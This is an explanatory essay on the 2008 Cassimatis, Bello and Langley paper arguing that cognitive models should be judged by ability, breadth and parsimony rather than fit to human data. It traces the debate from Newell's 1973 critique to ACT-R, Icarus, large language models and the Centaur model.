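# Cassimatis, Bello and Langley on judging cognitive models by ability, breadth and parsimony

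## The 2008 paper and the practice it questioned

"Ability, Breadth, and Parsimony in Computational Models of Higher-Order Cognition", by Nicholas Cassimatis, Paul Bello and Pat Langley, was published in *Cognitive Science* in December 2008. It discusses how to evaluate cognitive models, the computer programs or sets of equations that researchers build to reproduce and explain how people perform mental tasks. Cassimatis, Bello and Langley proposed three criteria for models of higher-order cognition, which includes reasoning, problem solving, conversation and learning, as opposed to simple perception or reaction. Ability is how well a model does these things compared with people, breadth is the range of situations in which it can do them, and parsimony is how few mechanisms it posits. They held that a close fit to experimental data, though valuable for other reasons, does not address any of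 the three.

That last claim challenged the field's usual practice of using fit as a primary criterion for judging models. Fit is how closely a model's output matches measured human data, such as error rates or reaction times.

This account of the 2008 paper is based on its published abstract and on works that discuss it. Cassimatis, writing without Bello and Langley, had already made a closely related case in detail in *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science have the Same Problem* (2006). He argued that a researcher could do excellent work by the cognitive science standards of the time and still make little progress towards understanding human intelligence.

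### What modellers build and how they test it

Busemeyer (2006), in *Methods for Cognitive Modeling*, asks how a naturalist learns to sort wild mushrooms into the poisonous, the edible, and the harmless but inedible. One answer, the prototype model of categorisation, is that the learner averages the examples met so far in each category, then assigns a new mushroom to the category whose average it most resembles. When written as equations, the model makes definite predictions about which mushrooms people will misclassify and how often.

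The prototype model deals with one kind of task, whereas a cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories, representations and processes within which researchers build models of many tasks. A leading example is ACT-R, developed by John Anderson and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. In ACT-R, cognition emerges from the interaction of several relatively independent modules, which Anderson (2008) illustrates with the equation 7x + 3 = 38. A visual module extracts information about the equation, and a retrieval module retrieves relevant arithmetic facts, such as 38 - 3 = 35. An imaginal module, which holds the working picture of the problem, uses that fact to change the picture to 7x = 35. Retrieving the fact that 35 / 7 = 5 then gives x = 5. Rules of the form "if the situation is like this, do that" determine which step comes next.

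A modeller who moves from algebra to another task writes new rules and supplies new facts but keeps the same modules. Many modellers work without such a constraint. Terry Stewart, a cognitive modeller, says researchers commonly stick with a model that they or their supervisor invented and evaluate it only on the task it was invented for. He thinks this leads to a proliferation of under-tested models, which the ACT-R community actively tried to combat.

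With or without an architecture, the usual test runs along the same lines. The researcher gives people a task and records what they do; for ACT-R the record was long a matter of keystroke timings and eye movements. The model then performs or simulates the same task. Most models have free parameters, numbers that the theory leaves open, such as how long it takes to retrieve a fact from memory, and the researcher adjusts these until the gap between model and people is as small as possible. A common measure of the gap is the root-mean-square error. If the model predicts p₁, p₂ and so on in N conditions, and people's measured results are d₁, d₂ and so on, then

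RMSE = √( Σ(pᵢ − dᵢ)² / N ).

Squaring stops misses in opposite directions from cancelling out, and makes large misses count for more than small ones.

Cassimatis wrote in 2006 that good modellers also want their model to predict behaviour in other versions of the task, or in different tasks. He granted that when one model with a few parameters does this, there is good evidence that its mechanisms correspond, at least roughly, to real ones. He called the drive to do this kind of work the "model fit imperative".

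How well a model fits human data can differ from how well it does the task, as an invented example shows. Suppose people attempt four types of problem, and two models predict their error rates. Model A is a stored table with one number for each type. Model B solves the problems itself and gets every one right, so its predicted error rate is zero for each type.

| Problem type (invented data) | People's errors | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
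|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| 3 | 40% | 41% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 58% | 0% |

Model A misses by 2, 2, 1 and 2 percentage points. The squares of these errors add up to 13 and their mean is 3.25, so the root mean square error is about 1.8 points. Model B misses by 10, 20, 40 and 60 points. Its squared errors add up to 5,700 and their mean is 1,425, which gives an error of about 37.7 points. Model A is about twenty times better by this measure, even though it has no mechanism for solving problems and so cannot solve any.

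Model B also has a serious gap, since it doesn't explain why people find the fourth type so much harder than the first. Few researchers would publish anything as bare as Model A. But this extreme example is useful because it separates a model's error score from its ability to do the task, which real models usually mix, and so shows that the score doesn't indicate whether a model can do the task.

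### The special issue and its authors

The paper came out in a special issue on how to evaluate cognitive models, edited by Kevin Gluck, Paul Bello and Jerome Busemeyer. The online computer science index dblp lists a short introduction by the three editors and seven papers (*Cognitive Science, Volume 32, 2008*, 2008). Bello and Busemeyer also each co-wrote one of the papers. Because Bello helped edit the issue, the inclusion of his paper is weak evidence of what people outside its authors' circle thought of it.

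Much of the rest of the issue was about making the comparison between models and data fairer or more demanding. Modellers already knew that a good fit can mislead. Model A has four adjustable numbers for four data points, so its builder could have entered 10, 20, 40 and 60 and got a perfect score of zero. The builder could also have matched the data if people had found the first type hardest and the fourth easiest. Because Model A could fit any result, it deserves little credit for fitting the actual one.

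Mark Pitt and colleagues proposed measuring this flexibility with parameter space partitioning. The method explores the range of a model's parameter settings and sorts the outputs into qualitatively different patterns, which shows how many results the model could have produced besides the one that people gave. They used it to compare two connectionist (neural-network) models of speech perception. Shiffrin and colleagues (2008) reviewed existing methods in *A survey of model evaluation approaches* and judged most of them useful in specific settings but limited as a general assessment. They preferred hierarchical Bayesian evaluation, in which researchers typically estimate each participant's parameters and how those parameters vary across the group, using probability distributions to express the uncertainty at both levels.

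Rhiannon Weaver proposed likelihood methods for ACT-R. The likelihood of a model is the probability it assigns to the observed data, so the approach treats variation among people as something the model should explain, whereas a comparison of averages would hide it. Anderson and colleagues turned to brain imaging because, as Anderson acknowledged, keystrokes and eye movements had failed to test detailed assumptions about which modules are active during a task. If each module corresponds to a particular brain region, the model also predicts when each region should be active, and brain scans can test that prediction.

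All of these improve on a bare error score, and several would reveal Model A's flaws, but none would help Model B. A likelihood test would penalize Model B more than the error score does, because the model gives zero probability to any human mistake, so a single wrong answer from one participant rules it out. Cassimatis, Bello and Langley wanted models to receive a different kind of credit that better statistics could not provide.

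Their backgrounds help to explain why. Cassimatis worked in the cognitive science department at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and had come to the subject by trying to build intelligent systems. His thesis, *Polyscheme*, describes a cognitive architecture of the same name that combines several ways of representing knowledge and drawing inferences, on the principle that different aspects of a situation call for different ones. Langley had worked on machine learning and on programs that model scientific discovery, and had developed an architecture called Icarus. The two already shared an interest in human-level intelligence. In summer 2006, *AI Magazine* published a special issue on the topic (Vol. 27, No. 2), which Cassimatis introduced with Erik Mueller and Patrick Winston and which included Langley's article on cognitive architectures and general intelligent systems.

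Bello worked at the Office of Naval Research, which funds research for the US Navy. *Support for the 30th Annual Meeting of the Cognitive Science Society* (Sanchez, 2008), a grant report from that October, lists him as the office's contact. His fellow editors Busemeyer and Gluck came from nearby fields. Busemeyer is a mathematical psychologist, and Gluck wrote *Barriers, Bridges, and Progress in Cognitive Modeling for Military Applications* (2008) at the Air Force Research Laboratory in Mesa, Arizona.

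Military funders had reasons to want both fit and ability. The Office of Naval Research's fact sheet *Hybrid Neurocognitive Architectures for Human Systems Design* promises autonomous systems that can reason about their actions when facing adversaries on a changing battlefield, as well as ever more faithful models of individual warfighters. An autonomous system has to be able to do its job, and making fewer mistakes than a person is no drawback. But a simulated pilot that never errs is useless for predicting where real pilots will go wrong. Much of the disagreement over fit looks less stark when one considers what each model is for.

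### Newell's complaint

The dispute goes back to *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, in which Allen Newell (1973) asked whether the experimental psychology of the day was producing a coherent body of knowledge. Newell, of Carnegie Mellon, was a pioneer of both artificial intelligence and the simulation of human thought on computers. He was commenting on the papers of a symposium, and he thought each was excellent but could not see how they fitted together.

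Newell listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered and were exploring, and 24 either-or questions that they hoped experiments would settle, such as whether mental processing is serial or parallel and whether there is one memory store or two. He likened this to a game of twenty questions with nature, in which each experiment gets one yes-or-no answer. But the questions never seemed to get answered. In one of his examples, people who hear two series of items at once, one in each ear, find it easier to report everything from one ear and then everything from the other than to report the items pair by pair. Donald Broadbent had explained this in the 1950s by the time it takes to switch attention between channels. Hundreds of papers later, a 1972 article proposed instead that items fade from short-term memory while waiting to be reported. Newell was confident that this would not settle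 the matter either.

Part of his diagnosis was that people can perform the same task by quite different methods, depending on their goals, their knowledge and small details of the set-up. Unless a theory limits which methods are available, someone can always propose a new one to explain an old result. What the theories lacked was a control structure: an account of what determines which mental operation comes next. Even Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin's celebrated model of memory, which matched several tasks with quantitative precision, left this part out and relied on a separate model for each task. (Shiffrin is the same researcher who led the survey in the 2008 issue.)

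Newell suggested three ways forward, which he did not regard as mutually exclusive. First, psychologists could build complete processing models, programs that carry out the experimental task. Second, they could direct a series of studies at one complex task, such as chess. He admired a thesis by Donald Dansereau on how people multiply numbers like 17 and 638 in their heads, because Dansereau had estimated the model's parameters from separate small experiments rather than tuning them to the timing data the model was supposed to predict. Third, they could keep the many small tasks and build a single system to perform them all, which would have to take in the instructions for each task as well as carry it out.

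Two of these proposals come close to what Cassimatis, Bello and Langley would ask for in 2008. A program that must carry out a task needs some ability, and a single system for many tasks needs breadth and cannot easily have a new mechanism for every result. When William Chase and Herbert Simon linked chess skill to recognizing familiar patterns on the board, Newell similarly replied that turning this into a theory of mastery would require writing a program that worked this way and seeing whether it played like a master. He also thought that artificial intelligence, despite its critics, had the ingredients for cumulative progress that psychology lacked, since new programs kept appearing that did everything earlier ones did and more.

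Newell wanted more data. He hoped that the list of phenomena would double within ten years, but he worried about how they would fit together. His target also differed somewhat from that of the 2008 paper, because he was complaining about experiments without complete models. By 2006 the models existed. Cassimatis thought that cognitive modelling, at its best, avoided many of the mistakes Newell had warned against, but it bothered him that a modeller could meet the field's standards on task after task without ever explaining how people work out what to do when nobody has laid down the steps in advance.

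## What ability, breadth and parsimony mean, and how research can advance them

Each of the three criteria in the 2008 abstract resembles something that modellers already measured, and much of the argument turns on the differences.

### The criteria and their near neighbours

A model's ability is different from how accurately it predicts human errors, as the example of Models A and B showed. A model meets the standard for ability if it performs as well as people do and, on the natural reading, also if it performs better. It can do so without working the way a person does. A pocket calculator, for example, has more ability at long division than most people, but nobody thinks it divides as they do.

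Breadth is different from generalisation to new data, though the two are easily confused. A researcher might fit the prototype model to half of a naturalist's decisions about mushrooms and test it on the other half. If the model predicts those decisions well, it has captured something stable about how the naturalist sorts mushrooms. Breadth would require the same model to do other things, such as planning a route through the wood or explaining to a companion why one mushroom is dangerous. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, describe a similar shift in machine learning, where generalisation first meant success on new data and now also means success in new settings.

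Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues distinguish two common meanings of parsimony in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025). A model is parsimonious by components if it has few meaningful parts, such as causes or mechanisms. It is parsimonious by constraints if it could match only a few patterns of data, which modellers often try to ensure by limiting the number of adjustable parameters. Cassimatis, Bello and Langley's 2008 criterion is about mechanisms, so it is a form of parsimony by components.

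The two meanings often go together, because an extra adjustable part usually makes a model more flexible. But quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, has many theoretical components and still makes extremely precise predictions. A nonlinear equation with a single parameter, on the other hand, can trace anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant. The flexibility measures in the rest of the 2008 special issue would identify that equation as too flexible, but a model with fifty rigid mechanisms could pass them.

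A model can easily do well on one or two of the criteria and still be of little use as an account of human thought. In 2006, Cassimatis discussed chess programs, which critics often cite as AI that succeeds by brute force without shedding light on human intelligence. He pointed out that these programs only play chess, whereas people learn new games quickly and carry skills from one game to another. He thought that if researchers had responded to master-level chess programs by trying to build programs that could learn other games, instead of pushing on to grandmaster level, brute force would have failed and they would have needed new ideas.

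One could get breadth by bundling a chess program, a route planner, a translation program and a calculator with a switch that picks the right one for each task. The bundle would lack parsimony, because each new task needs another program, and nothing in it explains how a person who has learned chess comes to learn draughts. A program that answers every question at random is both broad and parsimonious, since it uses one mechanism in every situation, but it has no ability.

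### Five kinds of research

In their abstract, Cassimatis, Bello and Langley recommended five activities: modelling within a cognitive architecture, doing AI research, measuring and expanding a model's ability, finding mappings between the structures of different domains, and trying to explain several phenomena in one model. They drew on other sciences, the history of cognitive science and current research programmes to argue that all five had already helped people understand higher-order cognition.

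Langley's Icarus is an example of work within an architecture. It is designed for agents that act in a physical or simulated world. It has separate long-term memories for concepts, which describe situations, and skills, which describe ways of acting. On each cycle, the program infers which concepts apply to what it perceives and selects a skill that serves its current goal. If no skill applies, it works backwards from the goal to smaller subgoals, and when this succeeds it stores the solution as a new skill. Like ACT-R, Icarus uses the same mechanisms for different tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving in a simulated city.

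Building many models in one architecture makes for parsimony, but it doesn't guarantee breadth. Rosenbloom (2025), in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, notes that researchers have found it hard to evaluate a cognitive system as a whole, rather than as a collection of models built and tested one at a time. Each model may use only a small part of the architecture, and modellers write much of the model's knowledge by hand. Ten successful models in one architecture are better evidence of breadth than ten unrelated models, but weaker evidence than one system that can do all ten tasks.

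The case for AI research is partly historical. Cassimatis pointed out in 2006 that AI researchers had helped develop search, neural networks, Bayesian networks and production rules (such as the if-then rules in ACT-R), all of which cognitive modellers now use. He also thought AI had made it respectable to talk about mental representations. Many philosophers and psychologists had distrusted the idea because such representations seemed to require a little man in the head to read them.

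Cassimatis didn't think all AI research helped, though. A researcher can build a good career on faster planning programs or more accurate programs for labelling parts of speech without showing that either is relevant to human-level intelligence. A proof that an algorithm follows the laws of probability also doesn't show that people solve the same problems. There is plenty of evidence that people don't reason in the normatively correct way, and he suggested that some of their flaws may be a trade-off for being able to solve the problems they do.

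Cassimatis illustrated how to measure and expand ability with a model of how people reason about physical events. He gave it sequences in which objects were partly hidden from view, some adapted from experiments in developmental psychology and others he made up. He kept looking for new kinds of scenario that required another form of reasoning, such as weighing probabilities or withdrawing a conclusion when an exception turned up, and then extended the model to handle them.

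Cassimatis used this work to illustrate four marks of a good challenge problem:

- It is difficult enough that a solution requires a real advance in the intelligence researchers can model.
- It is otherwise as easy as possible. Reasoning about a ball behind a screen takes far less background knowledge than reasoning about Middle East politics.
- It is incremental, so that researchers can show progress before they have a complete solution, for instance by handling a significantly wider set of scenarios.
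- It is general, in that it raises issues that underlie thinking in many other domains.

These requirements are sensible, but they don't stop a modeller from choosing scenarios that suit the model. Carvalho and Lampinen cite researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error from rewards, who warn against designing a problem and its solution at the same time. In one case, researchers added time limits and random restarts to a standard test in which a program must control a pendulum. The changes made exploration easier, which hid a weakness in the learning method they were testing. Cassimatis wrote some of his own scenarios, so his results would be more convincing if other people had set the problems.

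### Parsing a sentence as a physical event

Cassimatis bases his claim that physical reasoning is general on an example that maps grammar onto the physical domain. *Grammatical Processing Using the Mechanisms of Physical Inference* (Cassimatis, 2004) treats a spoken sentence as an event made up of smaller events, the words, so that many features of grammar have a physical counterpart.

| Grammar | Physical world |
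|---|---|
| Word, phrase or sentence | Event |
| Phrase within a larger phrase | Event that is part of a larger event |
| Word order | Order in time |
| "It" referring to the dog | Two sightings of the same object |
| Subject spoken far from its verb | Object that continues to exist out of sight |

Cassimatis had already used his Polyscheme architecture to model how infants reason about objects. To turn this model into a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, he represented each word as an event with a category and a time. He added grammatical knowledge to the modules that already dealt with categories, time, parts and physical constraints. Given "The dog John bought bit him", the parser infers from "dog" that a determiner (a word like "the" or "a") came before it, then concludes that this determiner is the "the" it has received. Physical reasoning can take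 the same form. Someone who sees that an object has fallen off a shelf infers that something pushed it and, on finding claw marks, may conclude that the push and a cat's walk along the shelf were the same event.

The most ambitious part of the paper deals with a rule of grammar that seems specific to language. In "The doctor Mary met at Bill's house likes herself", "herself" must refer to the doctor and can't refer to Mary. Linguists explain this by where the phrases sit in the sentence's structure, and some have argued that children must be born knowing such rules because they hear too little speech to learn them.

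Cassimatis explained it by a process he called part inhibition. The parts of a moving object usually stay together, so an observer can save effort by attending to the whole object and suppressing its parts. In the sentence, "Mary", "Bill's house" and "house" are all parts of a longer phrase, so the model suppresses them as candidates for "herself". This leaves the whole phrase, which refers to the doctor. The explanation needs some limit, because otherwise the model would also suppress that phrase, which is itself part of the sentence.

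If the mapping holds, a model can cover a second domain without a new mechanism, gaining breadth without losing parsimony. But Cassimatis acknowledged that he had dealt with only one of many such rules, that the model still had to be extended to more languages, and that experiments had yet to confirm the role of part inhibition. He also illustrated the parser with example sentences but gave no success rate, so the paper is better evidence for breadth and parsimony than for ability.

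Part inhibition is also a small example of one model explaining several phenomena, since it covers both a habit of attention and a rule of grammar. Dario Salvucci's "supermodels", which Rosenbloom cites, do this on a larger scale, with one system explaining behaviour in a range of domains. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) likewise want to apply a single process, analogical comparison, to visual reasoning, textbook problems and moral decisions.

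*Modeling Visual Problem Solving as Analogical Reasoning* (Lovett and Forbus, 2017) applies this process to Raven's Progressive Matrices, a hard intelligence test made up of visual puzzles. The model aligns the relations among the parts of two images to find their similarities and differences, and can then use these in further comparisons. If the images don't align, it describes them differently and repeats the comparison. The model matches the performance of adults, which is a direct measure of ability, though only on one kind of puzzle.

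### Large language models as a hard case

Large language models do far better on ability and breadth than any cognitive model that existed in 2008. Developers first train them to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, and this training gives them mechanisms for tasks as different as arithmetic and answering questions. They can converse, solve problems and pick up a new task from a few examples. Rosenbloom, who helped create the cognitive architecture Soar, writes that any single generative system, such as a language model, covers a much broader range of problems than any individual cognitive system.

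Parsimony is harder to judge because a large model may have trillions of learned parameters. Rosenbloom separates a theory's architecture, the part that stays fixed, from its variable content. In Newton's law of gravitation, the equation is the architecture, and the masses and distance are the content. In a language model, the network design and learning procedure are the architecture, and the learned parameters are the content.

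He judges that generative architectures are usually more minimal than cognitive ones, since a fairly small set of equations describes them. But he warns that they may be small because they leave out things such as learning during use and deliberate reasoning. The point about reasoning is much weaker now that developers train models to work through long problems step by step. For whole trained systems, he finds neither kind clearly more minimal, because nobody knows well enough how far training compresses what a network learns, or how that compares with the compression in symbolic rules.

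The Deep Q-Network of 2015, an older system that Carvalho and Lampinen cite, shows why the choice of level matters. It was a single network design that mastered about 50 Atari video games with the same settings, but its developers trained a separate network for each game. The design was broad and parsimonious, while each trained network was as narrow as a chess program.

Which level to count depends on what the model is meant to explain. If it is meant to explain how people acquire their abilities, the learning rule is the natural thing to count. But the training data are then part of the explanation, and a theorist has to say what they correspond to in a human life. Carvalho and Lampinen concede that theories of this kind often merge evolution, childhood development and short-term learning into one optimisation process. A single learning rule may therefore represent several human ones.

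If the question is how an adult understands a sentence, the relevant model is the trained network, but counting every parameter as a mechanism would be a mistake. Dubova and colleagues mention a model of working memory with thousands of simulated neurons that is hard to follow neuron by neuron but makes sense at the level of brain areas. Likewise, a fair count for a language model would count the mechanisms researchers find inside it, and nobody yet has that number for most of what these models do.

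A comparison of parsimony has to count both models at the same level. A modeller who counts the modules of ACT-R but leaves out the rules written for each task can't count all the parameters of a language model. When the count covers only architectures, language models do well on all three of the 2008 criteria. Anyone who still doubts that these models explain human thought needs a further reason, such as evidence that people use different mechanisms.

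### Is parsimony a virtue?

Dubova and colleagues argue that a general preference for parsimonious models can hold science back, and that parsimony and complexity each have their uses. One of those colleagues, Richard Shiffrin, also worked on the 2008 survey.

Part of their case comes from statistics. The traditional worry is that a model with too many parameters will fit the noise in its data and predict badly. They illustrate this with curves fitted to noisy data from a cubic equation. A straight line is too simple, a cubic curve predicts well and a curve of degree twenty predicts badly. But a curve of degree one thousand predicts well again, a pattern known as double descent. This is probably because the fitting procedure favours smooth solutions, even though no one explicitly programmed it to. It remains unclear how well such models perform in entirely new settings.

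They also argue that oversimplified models can mislead researchers. In a simulation by Dubova and others, simulated scientists learned more when they chose experiments at random than when their current, flawed models guided the choice. The paper also links parsimony to the fragmentation that Newell complained about, in which psychologists study attention, perception, memory and categorisation separately, with simple models for narrow experiments. Attempts to cover many tasks tend to produce more complex models, such as cognitive architectures.

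Breadth and parsimony, two of the 2008 criteria, seem to conflict, since breadth pushes modellers towards complexity. A defender can reply that parsimony only makes sense relative to the range of things a model explains. Fifty separate models of fifty tasks, with two mechanisms each, may need a hundred mechanisms, while a single architecture with ten might handle all the tasks. The architecture would then be the more parsimonious account of the whole set, even though each small model is simpler than it is. Rosenbloom uses the term "exuberance" for a similar idea, how much a theory covers relative to its size.

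The statistical results are also less damaging than they look, because they mainly concern predictive accuracy and parsimony by constraints, whereas Cassimatis, Bello and Langley cared about explanation and the number of mechanisms. Dubova and colleagues themselves see a place for parsimony later, when researchers compress a successful complex model into a simpler one. Psychologists did this when they used a complex machine-learning model of about 40 million moral decisions from the Moral Machine project to refine simpler theories of moral judgement.

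Part of the challenge still stands, because the mind may really consist of a great many mechanisms. Rosenbloom observes that some architecture builders prefer minimal theories, as physicists do, while others accept many parts, as biologists do. If the second group is right, a strong preference for few mechanisms will lead to the wrong model. It seems safer to compare models on parsimony only when they have similar ability and breadth.

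### Testing models on more natural tasks

More recently, Carvalho and Lampinen have also argued for breadth. They want researchers to test the same model on a widening range of tasks that come closer to everyday life, because they worry that a theory built around one laboratory task may explain only that task. Mice typically need about 10,000 trials over several weeks to reach 67% accuracy on a standard two-choice test, but mice that were free to explore a maze with 63 junctions learned an efficient path to a reward after finding it only about ten times. In another study, 10% of people who read about a runaway trolley said they would push someone off a footbridge to save five others, but 65% did so in virtual reality.

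They also give an example in which a model's ability to do the task helped settle a dispute. Neuroscientists disagreed about whether people need the medial temporal lobe, a region best known for its role in memory, to pick the odd one out from a set of objects. Some thought it was necessary when the objects were "complex", but others found no such effect. Tyler Bonnen and colleagues ran the images from the earlier experiments through computer vision models. People needed the region only for the sets that the models failed on. The models succeeded on some of the "complex" sets and failed on others, which explained why the earlier experiments had disagreed.

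Carvalho and Lampinen conclude that a theory should combine a model that performs the same range of tasks as people with a simpler explanation of why the model behaves as it does. This suggests a way to handle parsimony in large networks, since the model can be complex as long as the explanation is simple. They exclude black-box models trained only to reproduce experimental data, such as Centaur, though they accept that these may help design experiments.

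Their position is close to that of the 2008 paper, which they don't cite. They do cite Newell's 1973 essay and his later book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, so the resemblance may come from Newell's influence on both. But they give human data a larger role than Cassimatis, Bello and Langley did. They first require that a model be able to perform a new task, then ask whether it predicts what people do on it.

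## Why a close fit to data may not explain intelligence

A modeller could accept the 2008 claim that fit does not address ability, breadth or parsimony and still fit data for other reasons, as long as nobody took the result as a measure of any of the three. Cassimatis had made a stronger claim in 2006. He argued that the model fit imperative, the drive to match and predict data on particular tasks, was not enough to lead researchers to an explanation of human intelligence and could even delay one.

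### The argument of 2006

Cassimatis wanted to know how unintelligent parts, such as neurons or transistors, can combine to behave intelligently. He said a solution must explain, among other things, how people deal with exceptions. A hill symbol on a map means there is a hill there, unless developers have since levelled it or the map shows shifting sand dunes. The exceptions have exceptions too, because the dunes may be part of a carefully preserved historical site. Nobody could learn all of these in advance, yet people recognise them almost instantly. People also find the relevant knowledge among everything they know, often in less than a second.

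His argument runs as follows:

1. The most basic fact that a theory of human intelligence has to explain is that people are intelligent. Explaining it means writing a program that behaves intelligently.
2. Reaction times and error rates help researchers choose between programs that can already do a task.
3. No existing program has human-level intelligence.
4. Researchers who want to explain human-level intelligence therefore have no candidates to choose between. Fitting detailed data comes too early, and may divert effort from finding a first candidate.

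Cassimatis used algebra to support the second premise. Mathematica, a commercial mathematics program, can solve equations, and so can systems of if-then rules like those in ACT-R. Since both can do the task, reaction times and errors are a good way to find out which is closer to what the brain does. But he thought the model fit imperative gave someone with a well-fitting model of memory no reason to go on to explain how people handle the map and its exceptions.

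The third premise describes the state of AI in 2006, when, as Cassimatis wrote, no cognitive model could fully understand language or solve problems that are simple for a young child. Language models have since made this premise outdated for conversation and much problem solving. By his own reasoning, fit is now more useful because researchers have several capable programs to choose between. He expected researchers to move on to finer data once they had a model that behaved intelligently. But developers train these networks instead of designing their mechanisms by hand, so having a capable program still leaves open much of the original question about how the parts combine.

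### Birds, aeroplanes and a scheduling assistant

To show how a close fit to data could mislead a whole field, Cassimatis imagined a science of birds that followed the standards of cognitive modelling. Its researchers might predict mating patterns, or how fast a bird flaps its wings given its speed and mass. Their predictions could be excellent without explaining how a bird can stay in the air when each of its parts would fall to the ground on its own.

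Suppose the Wright brothers had submitted their aeroplane to these researchers. It made no predictions about birds and its wings didn't flap, so by the field's standards it would hardly have counted as an achievement. Had the brothers tried to meet those standards by building a flapping machine, Cassimatis thought, they might have spent decades studying flapping rates before returning to aerodynamics and control. The real aeroplane showed that the principles behind it were enough to produce flight.

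One objection is that an aeroplane doesn't show how birds fly. Birds get their thrust from flapping, which Cassimatis treats as a distraction, whereas the Wrights used propellers. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the same comparison against current AI systems, arguing that a machine can't explain its natural counterpart if it works by different mechanisms.

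Cassimatis had an answer, because he set two conditions for understanding human intelligence. Researchers need a computational model that behaves as intelligently as a person, and some way of knowing that its mechanisms, "or at least its behavior", reflect what happens in people. The aeroplane meets only the equivalent of the first condition. Likewise, a program that reaches human ability by non-human means, as a calculator does with long division, would be only a candidate that researchers would still have to test against human data. The 2006 argument is therefore mainly about the order in which to do the work. The phrase "or at least its behavior" is its weak point, because a model could match human behaviour closely and still work quite differently.

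His other example is a system that can discuss someone's schedule as well as a human assistant. It takes in new information, answers questions, and asks for clarification when it is unsure. But its reaction times and error rates don't quite match people's. Cassimatis thought it would be absurd to tell its builders that they had made no progress towards understanding the mind. To satisfy the model fit imperative, they would have to run experiments on each component and adjust it to the results, which could take years if there were dozens of components. They also couldn't be sure they had chosen the components that matter. Meanwhile, other researchers would have to wait for the ideas that made the system work.

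Language models have made much of this example real, and cognitive scientists study them even though they don't respond at human speed. But Cassimatis expected the builders to have discovered how to find the right piece of knowledge among millions, and to be able to explain the method to others. The builders of language models discovered how to train a network to do this, and researchers are still working out how the trained network does it.

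### Stricter tests of fit

A defender of fit can reply that the problem is weak tests. Taatgen and van Rijn, in *Nice Graphs, Good R2, but Still a Poor Fit?*, describe a case in which the usual measures favoured the wrong model. They asked 16 students to reproduce two time intervals in alternation, 2 seconds and 3.1 seconds, and told them after each attempt whether it was too short, too long or correct. They gradually moved the target for the long interval up to 3.6 seconds and later down to 2.6. The target for the short interval stayed the same, but the students' short intervals drifted as well.

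Taatgen and van Rijn modelled this with ACT-R's timing and memory modules, using two sets of parameter values. They tuned the first set in the usual way, to bring the model's curves as close as possible to the students'. Its root-mean-square errors on the two graphs were 178 and 35 milliseconds, against 229 and 46 for the second set. They then measured how each attempt depended on earlier attempts and feedback. When students learned that a short interval had been too short, they made the next one about 110 milliseconds longer. The model made it 487 milliseconds longer with the first set and 170 milliseconds longer with the second. With the first set, the model's previous attempts also had almost no effect on its next one, unlike the students' previous attempts.

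The second model's success is less impressive than it looks, because Taatgen and van Rijn had tuned it to these same effects. They had not yet run it on the experiment's two other conditions, which would have been a fairer test.

They also point out that modellers can improve a fit without changing a parameter. A modeller can add a rule to lengthen a predicted response by 50 milliseconds, or another perceptual step to lengthen it by 200. These additions improve the fit but make the model less parsimonious. Taatgen and van Rijn think the only protection is to make modellers predict the results before collecting the data. They point to Pitt's method of mapping the results a model could produce as a way to check its flexibility. Another common safeguard, the Akaike information criterion, penalises a model for each adjustable parameter.

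These safeguards make a close fit much better evidence about mechanisms, but the task being modeled is still just as easy. Any program with a clock can reproduce a two-second interval, so even a perfect prediction of people's timing would be little help in explaining how they hold a conversation.

AI competitions reward ability directly, but can do so without regard to how people think. Lebiere, Gonzalez and Warwick, in *A Comparative Approach to Understanding General Intelligence*, contrast contests such as robot football, which reward the best possible performance, with comparisons of cognitive models, which reward the closest simulation of people. For a 2009 comparison, they chose a task in which the player must keep a stock, such as the water in a tank, steady while outside flows raise and lower it. People find such problems surprisingly difficult. In one study, nearly half of a group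 of highly educated graduate students couldn't predict even the general path of a stock from simple patterns of inflow and outflow. A program that controlled the stock perfectly would win an AI contest but be a poor model of those students.

Entrants could tune their models to one set of human data. The organisers chose new versions of the task and would then run the submitted programs on them unchanged. Entrants also had to explain in writing how their models worked, because Lebiere and colleagues considered fit "only a minimum standard" for a closer look at mechanisms. They argued that even good fits to good data can't settle which architecture is right, since different mechanisms can carry out the same computation. Testing models on new versions rewards some breadth, but only within one family of tasks.

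### Centaur

Centaur takes the model fit imperative much further, because its developers trained it to fit human choices across a wide range of experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) converted 160 psychology experiments into text to make Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened in the session so far. They kept Llama's own parameters fixed and trained only a set of added ones, 0.15% as many as the originals.

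Binz and colleagues measured fit by the average negative log-likelihood. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the choice a person actually made on occasion i, then over N choices

NLL = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ.

Lower scores are better. For people whose data was not used in training, Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and a collection of specialised cognitive models scored 0.56. A score of 0.44 corresponds to giving the actual choice a typical probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for a score of 0.56. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them.

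Centaur also predicted people's choices in some new situations. In the two-step task, players choose a spaceship that usually flies to a particular planet, then choose an alien there who may give them treasure. When the story used magic carpets instead of spaceships, Centaur scored 0.51 and a specialised model scored 0.61, where lower is better. Centaur also predicted answers to logical reasoning questions better than Llama did, although Psych-101 contains no logical reasoning experiments.

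Centaur's fit and its ability come largely from different sources. Most of its ability comes from Llama's original training, and Binz and colleagues found that the extra training left its scores on standard AI tests stable and improved some. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. With enough added parameters, a model of only 0.6 billion parameters predicted new participants as well as their reproduction of Centaur did. A model that small is far less capable than one with 70 billion parameters, so a similar fit does not imply similar ability.

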